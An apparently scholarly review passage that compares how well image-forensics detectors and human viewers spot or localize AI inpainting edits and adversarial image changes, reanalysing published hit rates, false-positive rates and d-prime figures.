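*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* attributes the low scores for Firefly and FLUX.1 partly to the quality of their output. Those tools also had the smallest masks, so the table cannot separate the effect of quality from that of mask size. The scores below 0.5 may come from the choice of real photographs for comparison. On a dataset containing only FLUX.1 edits, the same detector scored 0.52.

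The results also suggest indirectly that DINOv3 detects small edits well only when the background has been redrawn. One of the datasets comes from *TGIF* (2024), and most of its masks cover less than 20% of the image. Half of its edited images keep the original background, and the other half have a redrawn one. DINOv3 had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92 for the two generators on the redrawn half, but only 0.69 on the whole dataset. If both tests used the same real photographs, its AUROC on the images with original backgrounds must have averaged about 0.44, which is no better than chance.

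Across all the paper's datasets, DINOv3 scored higher on edits classed as masked inpainting (0.71) than on edits classed as full regeneration (0.60). Mask size could account for the whole difference, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier comparison. The masked group included several tools with masks averaging 56% of the image, while the regenerated group included the small Firefly and FLUX.1 edits.

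### When authentic pixels cancel the evidence

A detector can also miss an edit because it counts the authentic part of the picture as evidence that the whole image is real. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, studied detectors whose last step is a weighted sum of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i h_i + b.$$

Each $h_i$ measures how strongly a pattern appears in the image and is never negative, so a pattern raises the score towards "fake" if its weight is positive and lowers it towards "real" if its weight is negative. In a partly edited photograph, the untouched area contains many patterns with negative weights, which can cancel the evidence from the edited region.

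Rajan and Lee retrained only the weights in this sum and left the rest of the network unchanged. They set any negative weight to zero after each training step, so authentic patterns could no longer lower the score. They tested the retrained network on photographs edited with Stable Diffusion, using groups of 300 edited images and 6,000 real ones. They measured average precision, which summarises how many of the highest-scoring images are edited. Random scores would give about 5 out of 100 with this mix of images.

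In the group with the least editing, Corvi and colleagues' detector scored 6.1 before retraining and 97.5 afterwards. A second detector's score rose from 49.7 to 99.7. Retraining produced by far the largest improvement of any training change discussed here, but the edits were large, adding up to 50% of the image's pixels in that group, counting a pixel again each time the tool edited it.

The method may help less with an edit that covers 4% of the image. The network averages each feature over the whole image before adding up the score, so a small region still contributes little even when nothing cancels it. Rajan and Lee did not test such small edits or compare original backgrounds with redrawn ones, and Nebioglu and colleagues did not include the retrained detectors in their benchmark. Retraining also did not remove every misleading cue, since enlarging a real photograph still made the detector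 more likely to call it fake.

### Models that mark the altered region

Localisation models usually look for a region that does not match the rest of the picture, for example in its noise or compression. An authentic background gives them something to compare the edit with, so restoring it should help them. Mareen and colleagues confirmed this with images from six inpainting models. The table shows average F1 scores, where 1 means that the model marked exactly the right pixels:

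| Localisation model | Original background | Redrawn background | Redrawn background, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | not tested |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Image-level detectors showed the opposite pattern. *TGIF* had already reported in 2024 that some localisation models worked only on edits that kept the original background, while some image-level detectors recognised redrawn images but could not locate the edit. Running both would cover more cases than either alone, but it is unclear how many false alarms this would produce. Mareen and colleagues calculated the F1 scores only on edited images, so the scores do not show how often a model would mark a region in an untouched photograph.

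Another test reproduced the result for TruFor but not for CAT-Net. *DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) used a new dataset in which half of the edited images kept their original background. TruFor scored 0.71 on that half and 0.16 on the other, while CAT-Net scored 0.12 and 0.02. CAT-Net looks for inconsistencies in JPEG compression, so its results probably depend on how the researchers saved the images. Compressing an image again before sharing it could weaken this kind of evidence.

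Some localisation models seem to respond to objects as well as to traces of editing. When Mareen and colleagues replaced object-shaped masks with random rectangles, TruFor's F1 on one version of FLUX.1 fell from 0.73 to 0.58, even with the original background in place. An edit to an empty wall or a patch of sky may therefore be harder for TruFor to find than a replaced object.

*Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* tested how well models locate edits in images that differ from their training data. It used 530,640 images from news outlets and from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, with 11 editing methods. MMFusion, trained on news photographs, scored a pixel-level AUROC of 0.968 on other news photographs edited by familiar methods and 0.738 when the methods were new. When trained on COCO instead, it scored 0.967 on COCO images, 0.886 on news photographs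 edited by the same methods, and 0.565 on news photographs edited by new methods.

Standard techniques for making models more adaptable did not reliably improve their scores on new editing methods. One raised MMFusion's score from 0.738 to 0.807 but lowered EVP's from 0.816 to 0.773.

The study also found that pixel-level AUROC was generally higher for small edits than for large ones, which seems to contradict the whole-image results. Its explanation is that most pixels in a slightly edited image are authentic, so a model that tends to call pixels authentic will do well. That tendency would raise accuracy, but it would not by itself raise AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks the pixels. The models also marked a low share of the altered pixels in large edits, which is better evidence that they are biased toward calling pixels authentic. For small edits, a model with a high pixel-level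 AUROC can still mark many authentic pixels as altered, as in the earlier example of an attack on 1% of a picture.

The models found edits that people judged realistic about as well as those people judged unrealistic, with scores usually differing by less than two points out of 100. A model may therefore miss an edit that a person would find obvious.

### Training detectors on restored images

The most direct remedy is to train on images with restored backgrounds, so that a detector cannot rely on the trace alone. Nebioglu and colleagues tried several training mixtures with EfficientNet, a standard image classifier. The last column shows its accuracy on edits by FLUX.1, a tool not used in training.

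| Training images | Standard inpainting | Background restored | Background restored, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inpainting only | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| Half standard, half restored | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| One quarter standard, three quarters restored | 86.6% | 69.4% | 58.6% |

An equal mixture gained 11.4 points on restored images and lost 6.4 points on standard ones. The gain on FLUX.1 was only 3.7 points, so most of what the network learned was specific to the editing tools in its training data. Accuracy rose by about 7.5 points for each tenfold increase in images of the same kind, so going from 69% to 90% at that rate would take more than 500 times as many.

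A network based on CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, had the highest accuracy on restored images, 75.3%, after training only on restored images. Its accuracy and F1 score imply a hit rate of about 96% and a false-positive rate of about 45%. A moderator could not use a detector that flags nearly half of untouched photographs. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the paper does not report the hit rate at a low false-positive rate.

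B-Free gained less from further training because it was already more accurate. Training on an equal mixture raised its accuracy on restored images from 81.1% to 83.6% and its hit rate on small masks from 56% to 64%, while its accuracy on standard inpainting stayed at 96.8%. Training on standard inpainting alone lowered its accuracy on restored images to 62.8%, which suggests that more of the usual training data can make a detector worse at finding local edits.

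Changing the training labels can also help detectors locate edits. Training for localisation usually labels a redrawn background as authentic, even though it carries the same autoencoder trace as the edited region. Doi and colleagues instead labelled regions as untouched, redrawn or inpainted, which raised their model's average F1 over nine test sets from 0.60 to 0.64. On their own dataset, the model scored 0.72 with original backgrounds, almost the same as TruFor. With redrawn backgrounds, it scored 0.53 and TruFor scored 0.16.

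TruFor improved from 0.14 to 0.78 on redrawn images, so localisation is possible there too, but the improved version had trained on images from every generator in the test. Models that Mareen and colleagues trained on edits from a single generator did fairly well on that generator and badly on the others. Models trained only on object-shaped masks also did worse on random rectangles, so they may have learned from the labels to detect objects.

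Newer editing tools could make the trace less useful even when nobody restores the background. Corvi2023 was 95.1% accurate on standard inpainting by Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% on the later Stable Diffusion XL and 88.2% on FLUX.1, whose autoencoder keeps more detail. Restoring the original background reduced its accuracy to between 54% and 58% for all three. Nebioglu and colleagues could not run the same test on commercial editors that redraw the whole picture and give the user no mask, because nothing marks which part of the original to restore.

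A detector can lose accuracy when the location of the edit is unknown. Nebioglu and colleagues trained EfficientNet only on crops of the masked regions. It scored 88.7% when the test images were also crops, but 70.7% on whole images with standard inpainting and 59.5% on whole images with restored backgrounds. Because the edit's location is unknown in practice, Doi and colleagues move a window of 504 by 504 pixels across the image in overlapping steps and combine the results into a map. A small edit fills more of each window than it would of the whole image, but checking many windows also creates more chances for a false match.

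## Can people tell that an image was altered?

Restoring the original background around an inpainted region reduces people's accuracy much less than it reduces that of most detectors. Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 images each, one at a time, as real or AI-edited. The images included untouched photographs, standard inpainted images, and inpainted images with restored backgrounds. Participants had no time limit and received no feedback.

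They passed 71.6% of the real photographs as real, a false-positive rate of 28.4%. They flagged 63.8% of the standard inpainted images and 56.2% of the restored ones. The d-primes are

$$z(0.638) - z(0.284) = 0.92 \quad \text{and} \quad z(0.562) - z(0.284) = 0.73.$$

People's balanced accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 67.7% to 63.9%. In the same comparison, the detector Corvi2023 lost 39 points and the commercial service Hive Moderation lost 37.

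Participants flagged 56.2% of restored images and 28.4% of real photographs as altered, a gap of about 28 points, so they did better than guessing. Nebioglu and colleagues describe people as "close to guessing" on restored images because 56.2% is only 6.2 points above 50%. But people who guessed would flag restored images and real photographs at the same rate, which need not be 50%.

### What people noticed in the redrawn backgrounds

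Standard inpainting can visibly damage parts of a photograph that nobody meant to edit. To measure how much this helped participants, Nebioglu and colleagues looked only at trials in which the mask missed the most eye-catching part of the picture:

| Photographs | Eye-catching content outside the mask | Hit rate, standard inpainting | Hit rate, background restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Faces | 70.6% | 55.1% |
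| Street scenes | Signs and text | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Indoor scenes | None | 57.9% | 57.3% |

Restoring the background lowered the hit rate by 15.5 points on faces and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on indoor scenes. People are good at noticing when a face looks slightly wrong, and the autoencoder altered the faces even though they were outside the mask. In the quarter of trials where redrawing changed the background's appearance least, the hit rate on standard inpainting was 57.4%, about the same as with the original background.

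The hit rate on restored images was slightly lower for faces than for the other two kinds of photograph, so the figures don't support Nebioglu and colleagues' conclusion that whatever people can still detect after restoration comes mainly from faces. They also call edits to cluttered scenes "effectively imperceptible", but the 0.6-point difference is between two edited versions of a scene, so it doesn't show that people confuse edited scenes with real ones. The study gives one false-positive rate for all the real photographs, so readers can't calculate a separate d-prime for each kind.

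People flagged 59.4% of restored images with large masks and 54.3% of those with small masks. B-Free's hit rate on restored images fell much more, from 99% to 51%, as the masks got smaller.

### Whether people are an independent check

Nebioglu and colleagues argue that human review is "not an independent safety net", because people and detectors rely on the same trace and lose it at the same time. They cite people's score of 56.2% on restored images and many detectors' scores of about 55%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the human score is a hit rate and the detector scores are balanced accuracies. The detector Corvi2023 had a hit rate of only 11.4%.

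The indoor scenes are also evidence that people and detectors do not rely on the same trace. Restoration removed more spectral distortion from these images than from any other kind, and detectors' accuracy fell on every kind of photograph, but people's hit rate on indoor scenes barely changed. People seem to have relied on visible damage, especially to faces, while the detectors used a pattern that people mostly could not see. An image-by-image comparison would be needed to find out how many of a detector's misses a person would catch.

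The false alarms are a better reason to doubt that human review is a safety net. If one image in a hundred were altered and reviewers performed like these participants, about 98% of the images they flagged would be genuine. Reviewers could flag fewer images, but they would then miss more of the altered ones. Under the simple signal detection model, people with a d-prime of 0.73 would catch only about 5.5% of restored edits at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two commercial services caught 10% and 12% at about that rate, and B-Free caught 65% with about 3% false positives. People therefore do better than the commercial services only if someone can check many false alarms.

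### Two patches of the same size

A change can be obvious even when it is confined to a small region. Dutta and Zhang compared their IAP patch, which they designed to blend into a photograph, with ordinary adversarial noise, each confined to 14% of the image. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples.

Each participant saw 20 pairs of images, ten for each attack, with the altered image beside its original. They could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the altered image in 94.5% of judgements for masked noise (about 265 of 280) and 4.2% for IAP patches (about 12 of 280).

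Confining a change to part of an image therefore does not by itself hide it. Both attacks altered an area of the same size, so the difference must come from where each attack put its changes and what they looked like. The study did not include a whole-image version of either attack, so it cannot show whether confining noise makes it easier or harder to see.

Participants could say that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% figure does not mean that they did worse than chance. Guessing would have been correct half the time if they had been forced to choose left or right. Some may have had a weak suspicion that they did not act on, which a forced choice would have measured.

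Seeing the original makes the task much easier than most reviewers' work. The IAP result is therefore more striking, since people missed the patch even with the original beside it. The 94.5% probably overstates how often someone would notice masked noise in a single image. If a reviewer has an exact copy of the original, subtracting one image from the other with software would reveal either attack.

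### Hiding changes in busy regions

Dutta and Zhang placed their patch partly where texture would hide it. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, had tested this idea with noise that was not limited to a single patch. Their method measures how varied the grey values are around each pixel, using the entropy

$$S = -\sum_{p} p \log p,$$

where each $p$ is the share of nearby pixels that fall in one range of grey values. In a clear sky where every neighbour has the same value, the entropy is 0. In foliage or gravel it is high. The attack changes only pixels whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

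Limiting the noise in this way leaves the attack fewer pixels to change, so it usually needs more steps, and it changes each of those pixels more. In one example, cutting the average strength of the mask from 0.43 to 0.04 raised the number of steps from 14 to 86. The user study tested whether busy surroundings hide this stronger noise.

Göpfert and colleagues showed 35 people 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and asked whether the two images were identical. In a third of the pairs, they were. Another third showed a photograph beside a copy with noise everywhere, and the rest showed a photograph beside a copy with noise only in busy regions. Both kinds of attack had to make the classifier 99% certain of the same wrong label.

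Participants almost always recognised identical pairs. They called an altered pair "identical" much more often when the noise was confined to busy regions than when it covered the whole image. This is direct evidence that a local version of an attack can be harder for people to see than the whole-image version. But the experiment varied both the location and the extent of the noise. Noise confined to a smooth wall or clear sky might have been easier to see than noise spread over the whole image.

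The researchers suggest that the hidden noise works because it does not change where people look. The study recorded only which button people pressed, so it did not test that explanation.

### Image-scaling attacks without a warning

In all the experiments described so far, participants knew that some images might be altered. Kelly's 2024 survey began without that warning. Participants with some background in computing had to work out why an image classifier was performing badly on photographs of cats and dogs. They ranked four possible explanations: a problem with the model, a problem with its settings, a problem with the training images, or no problem at all. Every training image they saw contained an image-scaling attack that would turn a dog into a cat, or a cat into a dog, when software shrank the image.

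These attacks covered the whole image, and the researchers deliberately chose pictures on which they left strong, visible dots. Most of the 78 qualifying respondents suspected a problem with the training images, but only two said that someone had tampered with them. Another five mentioned noise. Others gave explanations such as biased sampling or dogs that had "too many cat features". After being told about the attack, 49% said they had considered one, far more than had mentioned it earlier.

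The survey then explained image-scaling attacks, including the dots they leave, and showed seven more images, three attacked and four clean. On average, respondents flagged 57.3% of the attacked images and 37.1% of the clean ones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.51. Respondents who had just learned about the attack flagged more of both the attacked and the clean images than those who already knew of it, so their higher hit rate may reflect greater suspicion rather than better detection.

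With only seven images, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Comparing the two stages also doesn't isolate the effect of a warning, because ticking a box beside an image is easier than thinking of tampering and writing it down. Neither stage tested a local attack, which, if made in the same way, would leave dots in only one part of the picture.

Two papers drew opposite conclusions about the threat from similar results of this survey. In each, seven people had noticed tampering or noise. *Social Engineering meets Image Scaling Attacks* (Kelly, Flannery and Chamon Garcia), with 65 qualifying responses, concluded that too many people had noticed something for the attack to be practical in a workplace, especially one with large teams. The 2024 paper, with 78 responses, called the attack viable. The point about teams is reasonable, because if each person has a 9% chance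 of noticing and they judge independently, there is a 61% chance that at least one person in a team of ten will notice.

### Whole-image noise at different strengths

Studies of whole-image noise show that visibility depends on the strength of the change. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and asked them whether each of 50 bird photographs had been altered. Participants first saw examples of strong and weak noise. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255.

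People missed the weakest noise nearly every time. They flagged most images at a noise strength of 4 and more than 80% at a strength of 8. The study's design probably raised these detection rates. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four altered, so they could compare each version with others they remembered. Someone who answered "altered" every time would have been right 80% of the time.

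These results suggest that confining noise to a region could make it easier to notice. In Reddy and Gujral's experiment, the range of one attack's noise nearly quadrupled when the attack was confined to the smallest mask. When noise covers a whole image, a similar increase, from 2 steps to 8, is enough for people to go from usually missing it to usually noticing it. A smaller region might partly offset this by giving people less noise to see, but Redgrave and Czajka did not vary the area.

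*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower hit rate at the same strength. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, adds noise to a picture so that a vision-language model describes something else. Participants, who knew to look for changes, saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order. They flagged 27.4% of attacked images at a strength of 8 and 42% at a strength of 16.

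Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants missed 58% of the stronger attacks even though they were looking for them. But participants wrongly flagged only 2% of clean images, so their d-prime was about 1.85, more than twice that for inpainting with restored backgrounds, despite a lower hit rate. If they had been as willing to flag images as participants in the inpainting study, who flagged 28.4% of clean ones, the simple model predicts they would have caught about 90% of the attacks. At a strength of 8, the false-positive rate was 6.9% and d-prime was about 0.88.

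The strength limit is also a poor predictor of how visible a particular attack will be. In a second test, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same limit of 16. All 40 images were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to choose those 20. Participants chose 84% of the AnyAttack images but only 32% of those from M-Attack-V2. These percentages rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates, because choosing 20 of the 40 images forced the four percentages to average 50%.

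### Testing whether a change is invisible

An experiment may find no significant difference between altered and real images because it had too few participants, so this result does not prove that people can't tell them apart. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an attack is invisible.

Participants rate images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out both $\Delta < -0.2$ and $\Delta > 0.2$. The researchers chose the margin of 0.2 after simulating how much the average rating of real images varied between groups of participants.

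One study tested six attacks that recolour an image or partly regenerate it with a diffusion model, without a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered images. All six attacks failed the study's test of imperceptibility by a wide margin, with $\Delta$ between 1.1 and 2.7, although earlier work had described such attacks as imperceptible. These results do not apply to faint noise, which changes an image in a different way.

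The least visible attack, AdvPP, fooled the target classifier on only 8% of images, while the most visible, NCF, fooled it on 92%. Attackers face a similar trade-off with patches, but among these six attacks, a more visible attack did not always succeed more often. A simple recolouring method had a lower success rate and a larger $\Delta$ than ACA, one of the diffusion attacks.

Subtle attacks also made people less sure about real photographs. The average rating of real images was between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but 0.59 in the one with AdvPP and 0.72 in the one with ACA. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Fazlija and colleagues think these participants had to examine every image more carefully. If so, hard-to-see alterations make reviewers spend longer on genuine images and trust them less, even when the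 reviewers catch the alterations.

By this standard, the 0.6-point difference on indoor scenes does not show that restoring the background had no effect there. There is stronger evidence that Dutta and Zhang's patch is hard to see, because people rarely found it even with the original image beside it. But that study also had no equivalence test, and it included no pairs of identical images to measure how often participants would call a clean image adversarial.

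### Reading an altered image correctly

People can notice a change without being misled by it. Earlier work took people's correct readings of altered handwritten digits as evidence that they could not perceive the changes. Zhou and Firestone questioned this by asking 200 people which wrong digit a machine had assigned to each image. Up to 14% of the pixels were altered in the 100 images. Individually, 89% of participants picked the machine's answer more often than chance, and participants as a group did so for 73% of the images. They must have seen at least some of the changes that the earlier work called imperceptible.

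Zhou and Firestone's participants could also guess the machine's answer for photographs with noise in one corner. The noise came from LaVAN, which had reported that such noise sometimes looks like a miniature version of the object the machine names. If a reviewer notices the noise, its appearance may help explain the machine's mistake.

### Why the hit rates differ

Three of the studies report both a hit rate and a false-positive rate for people who judged single images:

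| Alteration | Part of the image changed | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, original background restored | Edited region | 56.2% | 28.4% | 0.73 |
| Standard inpainting | Edited region and background | 63.8% | 28.4% | 0.92 |
| Image-scaling attack, after an explanation | Whole image | 57.3% | 37.1% | 0.51 |
| M-Attack-V2, strength 8 | Whole image | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
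| M-Attack-V2, strength 16 | Whole image | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

The local edit falls within the range of the whole-image attacks, so the table provides no evidence that people find local changes especially hard to detect. It doesn't rule this out either, because the alterations differ in kind and strength as well as area. Only the two inpainting rows come from the same experiment, and they differ mainly in damage to the background.

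Warnings probably affect all these figures. All the participants in the table knew that some images were altered, whereas people labelling training data or reading a news page usually have no reason to suspect a picture. Kelly's first stage comes closest to that situation, although its respondents were looking for a reason why a model had failed. Every image was altered, but only 9% of respondents mentioned tampering or noise.

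Seeing the original also affects whether people detect an alteration. Göpfert and colleagues, like Dutta and Zhang, showed people the original beside the altered image, which let them look for any difference. People who see only one image must judge whether something looks wrong, and an unusual but genuine photograph can mislead them. High hit rates from paired comparisons are therefore a poor guide to how well a moderator would do with a single image.

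The share of altered images also varied. It was three sevenths in Kelly's quiz, half in the main M-Attack-V2 test and in SCOOTER, and four fifths in Redgrave and Czajka's study. Every pair in Dutta and Zhang's study contained an altered image. People who see or expect many alterations may be more willing to report one, which affects hit rates much more than d-prime.

The participants were mostly students, people with technical training or members of the public recruited online, and none of the studies tested professional image reviewers as a group. Some studies screened their participants. Before its main task, SCOOTER required people to pass a colour-blindness test and then find the obviously modified image in at least five of six pairs. In its first experiment, 128 people began the process and 74 produced usable results. Sixteen of the others failed the six-pair test. SCOOTER's ratings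 therefore come from people who had shown they could spot obvious changes, and an unscreened group might do worse.

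## Can people tell which region was altered?

The 153 people in the study by Nebioglu and colleagues judged whether each image was real or edited, but the researchers did not ask them where the edit was. A person may correctly call a photograph edited because of an odd-looking but unaltered hand. Another may look straight at the edit, notice nothing wrong and call the image real. An experiment has to ask people to point to the altered region to find out whether they can identify it.

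### Correcting for lucky clicks

In the simplest test, people click on the region they think was altered. If that region covers 4% of the image, a random click lands in it 4% of the time. Accepting near misses raises this chance rate. For example, if the region and the image are both square, the region is 20% as wide as the image. Accepting clicks in a border around it that is 5% of the image's width makes the target 30% as wide as the image, and the chance rate rises to 9%.

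Suppose a person knows the location in a share $k$ of trials and clicks at random in the rest. If $c$ is the chance of a lucky click, the share of correct clicks is $p = k + (1-k)c$, so

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

If 50% of clicks are correct, $k$ is 48% with a chance level of 4%, but 34% with a coarse grid and a chance level of 24%.

When people guess, however, they tend to pick faces and other prominent objects rather than random places, and editors tend to change those same things. A better way to estimate how often guesses would be right by chance is to show other people the untouched photograph, ask them to guess which region was altered, and count how many pick the region that was changed in the edited version.

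People are much less likely to find the altered region by luck when they click only after calling an image altered, because they must then both flag the image without good reason and happen to click the right place. If people flag 28% of images without good reason and a random click succeeds 10% of the time, they will find the region by luck in about 3% of altered images.

### Looking at an edit without recognising it

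Chiao-Chieh Deng's *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* compared where people looked with what they concluded. The 59 participants viewed 60 base photographs, each either untouched or with one object replaced by AI. The edits were small (5–10% of the image area) or large (25–40%), and plausible or implausible. In one bedroom scene, the small edits replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large edits replaced the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Software restored the original backgrounds to keep the changes local. An AI model also checked the images for visible flaws, so that people wouldn't spot the implausible edits just because they were badly drawn.

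Participants looked at the edited region in 1,381 of 1,704 trials with an edited image (81%), but judged the image correctly in only 841 of the 1,704 (49%). They therefore looked at the edit and still called the image genuine in at least 540 trials, or 39% of those in which they looked at it.

Deng explains this with two stages. An edit must attract a person's gaze, and the person must then recognise that something is wrong. The table shows how the edit's size and plausibility affected each stage. The first row is a difference in gaze relative to the edit's area, and the other two are changes in log-odds.

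| Outcome | Large edit rather than small | Implausible edit rather than plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the edit, relative to its area | −1.956 (p < 0.001) | +0.160 (p = 0.411) |
| Correct judgement | +0.259 (p = 0.011) | +0.774 (p < 0.001) |
| Looked at the edit but missed it | +0.229 (p = 0.026) | −0.611 (p < 0.001) |

Only the three results with p < 0.001 remain significant after correcting for the study's twelve tests. They support the account that an edit's size affects whether people look at it, while its plausibility affects whether they recognise it as an edit. Implausibility roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement. Given 49% correct overall, this corresponds to about 40% correct for plausible edits and 60% for implausible ones.

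People spent more of their viewing time on large edits than on small ones, but small edits drew more gaze relative to their area. On average, large edits received 59.5% of viewing time and small ones 15.5%. A larger region also collects more gaze by chance. Taking the middle of each size range, gaze spread evenly over the picture would give a small edit 7.5% of the time and a large one 32.5%. People looked at small edits for about 2.1 times as long as that, and at large ones for about 1.8 times as long.

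This correction also sets a lower maximum for larger regions. A region covering a third of the picture can receive at most three times its expected share of gaze, while one covering 7.5% can receive about 13 times. The reported difference of 1.956 is also too large for the stated range of mask sizes, which could produce a difference of at most about 1.6 with average shares of 0.155 and 0.595. Some of the small edits may have covered less than 5% of the image, or the averages may come from different sets of trials.

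Even the corrected measure does not show that an edit attracted attention, because people look at dogs and beds whether or not they have been edited. Comparing gaze on the edited region with gaze on the same region of the untouched photograph would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the object, but Deng compares it only with evenly spread gaze. The evidence for the second stage is therefore stronger than the evidence for the first.

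In the table, people judged large edits correctly slightly more often than small ones, but when they looked at the edit, they also missed large ones slightly more often. These results seem contradictory, and neither is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If both effects are real, one explanation is that a person's gaze is almost certain to cross a large region, whereas people may look at a small one because something there has caught their eye.

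The study has other limits:

- Webcam tracking is imprecise, and 12.4% of the recorded gaze points fell outside the picture. Errors of this kind matter most for small edits.
- The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between photographs, which can make effects look more certain than they are. Adding a simple allowance for differences between photographs barely changed the effects of size on judgement.
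- The preprint does not report how often people called untouched photographs edited, so the 49% cannot be converted to a d-prime.
- Participants never had to mark the edited region. Some of the 841 correct judgements may therefore have been correct for the wrong reason.

### Change blindness and the unreported gorilla

Research on attention had already shown that people can look at something without noticing it. Deng cites an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) in which radiologists searching for lung nodules looked directly at an inserted picture of a gorilla and did not report it. The radiologists were looking for something else, so the experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a reviewer who is looking for anything odd. But it still shows that a record of where someone looked is poor evidence that they checked what was there.

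Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two versions of a scene. Nightingale and colleagues describe a method from Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) that alternates an original photograph with a changed version, with a blank screen between them. Observers often need many alternations to find the change, although they notice changes to important objects sooner. Later research found the same difficulty when the two versions were shown side by side.

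These results apply most directly to a reviewer who has the original for comparison. Someone judging a single image has to rely on general knowledge of how such scenes look. This may be why plausibility mattered so much in Deng's study, since people expect to see a cat on a bed but not a toaster.

Eye tracking also doesn't reliably show what people have detected. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of 23 studies, found no consistent gaze pattern on AI-generated material. One of those studies found that people's gaze was more concentrated on AI-edited images than on genuine ones, but concentrated gaze can mean suspicion, effort or interest.

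### Asking for a click as evidence

In *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images*, Schetinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) asked people whether photographs had been edited and, if so, to click on the part they thought was altered. Nearly 400 people gave 17,208 answers about 177 photographs, 80 of them unedited. In the other 97, someone had erased an object, copied part of the picture to another place, or pasted in part of a different photograph. The researchers mostly left out photographs with large or multiple edited regions.

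Participants who said that a photograph contained a forgery had to click on evidence of it. The researchers accepted clicks on the altered region, its close surroundings and related clues, such as the spot where a trophy added to a pedestal should have cast a shadow. They drew these areas by hand, without a fixed rule for their size, and acknowledge that a larger area makes a lucky click more likely.

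People found 46.5% of the altered photographs by this standard, and their overall accuracy was 58%. These figures and the numbers of answers imply that they wrongly flagged about 28% of the untouched photographs.

Luck can explain only a small part of the 46.5% hit rate. Even if participants had flagged 28% of the altered photographs for no good reason, and half of those clicks had landed in a valid area, they would have scored only 14%. Because participants had to click on the altered area, this result is better evidence of skill than the same hit rate on a yes-or-no question. However, after 20 seconds they could ask the website to black out an unaltered half of the picture, which doubles the chance that a random click in the remaining half will succeed.

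### Detecting compared with locating

In Nightingale and colleagues' first experiment, 707 people located 45% of the alterations, against a simulated chance level of 24%. They picked a box only if they had said the photograph was altered, and they said so for 60% of the altered photographs. If the 45% counts every altered photograph, as it appears to, picking boxes at random after those answers would have located only about 14% of the alterations (24% of 60%), so the comparison with 24% would understate how well people did.

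The second experiment, with 659 people, gives a clearer comparison because everyone picked a box, including those who had answered "no". They located 56% of the alterations. Chance was 17% in the simulation, which assumed that a guesser is equally likely to pick any box. It was 23% when the researchers calculated it from the boxes people picked on the untouched versions of the same photographs.

Of the single alterations, airbrushing, which whitened teeth or removed spots and wrinkles, had the largest gap between the two chance levels. Random picks would have found it 12% of the time, but people looking at the untouched photographs picked the same boxes 25% of the time, probably because faces attract attention. If accuracy were compared only with the 12% level, some of this preference would look like an ability to locate alterations.

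Nightingale and colleagues concluded that people are better at locating alterations than at detecting them. Participants were 33 to 39 percentage points above chance at locating, but only 12 points above chance at detecting. For detection, however, the researchers took chance to be 50%. The false-positive rate, 42%, is a better baseline. The formula for $k$ then puts the two tasks on the same scale:

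| Task | Correct on altered photographs | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 65% | 42%, the false-positive rate | 40% |
| Locating | 56% | 17%, random picks | 47% |
| Locating | 56% | 23%, picks on untouched photographs | 43% |

Most of the apparent advantage for locating the altered region disappears. The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess, which is cruder than the signal detection model, so a gap of a few points means little.

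The researchers also reported how often the two answers disagreed. In 18% of trials with an altered photograph, participants said it was altered but picked the wrong box. In 10%, they said it was unaltered but picked the right box. They located 56% of alterations in total, so they both detected and located about 46%, and neither detected nor located about 26%.

When participants correctly called a photograph altered, they chose the wrong region about 28% of the time. A hit rate of 65% falls to 46% if reviewers must also identify the region, and some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Participants who had answered "no" when asked whether a photograph was altered picked the right box about 28% of the time, only a little above chance, so asking people to guess a region after they have judged an image genuine would recover few of the alterations they missed.

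The results on plausibility differ from Deng's. In the first experiment, people were better at detecting physically impossible changes, such as a shadow on the wrong side of a face, but in the second they were worse. The amount of change was a better predictor. In the second experiment, the average colour difference from the original had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of people who located the alteration. Part of this probably comes from photographs that combined four kinds of alteration. These had more change, but the alterations also covered more boxes, so a random pick was right 39% of the time, compared with 11% or 12% for photographs with a single kind.

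The two studies also used "implausible" in different senses. In one, it meant physically impossible, like a shadow that points the wrong way. People process shadows quickly and accept them if they are roughly right. In the other, it meant physically possible but out of place, like a toaster in a dog's place, and anyone who recognises the objects can see that it doesn't belong.

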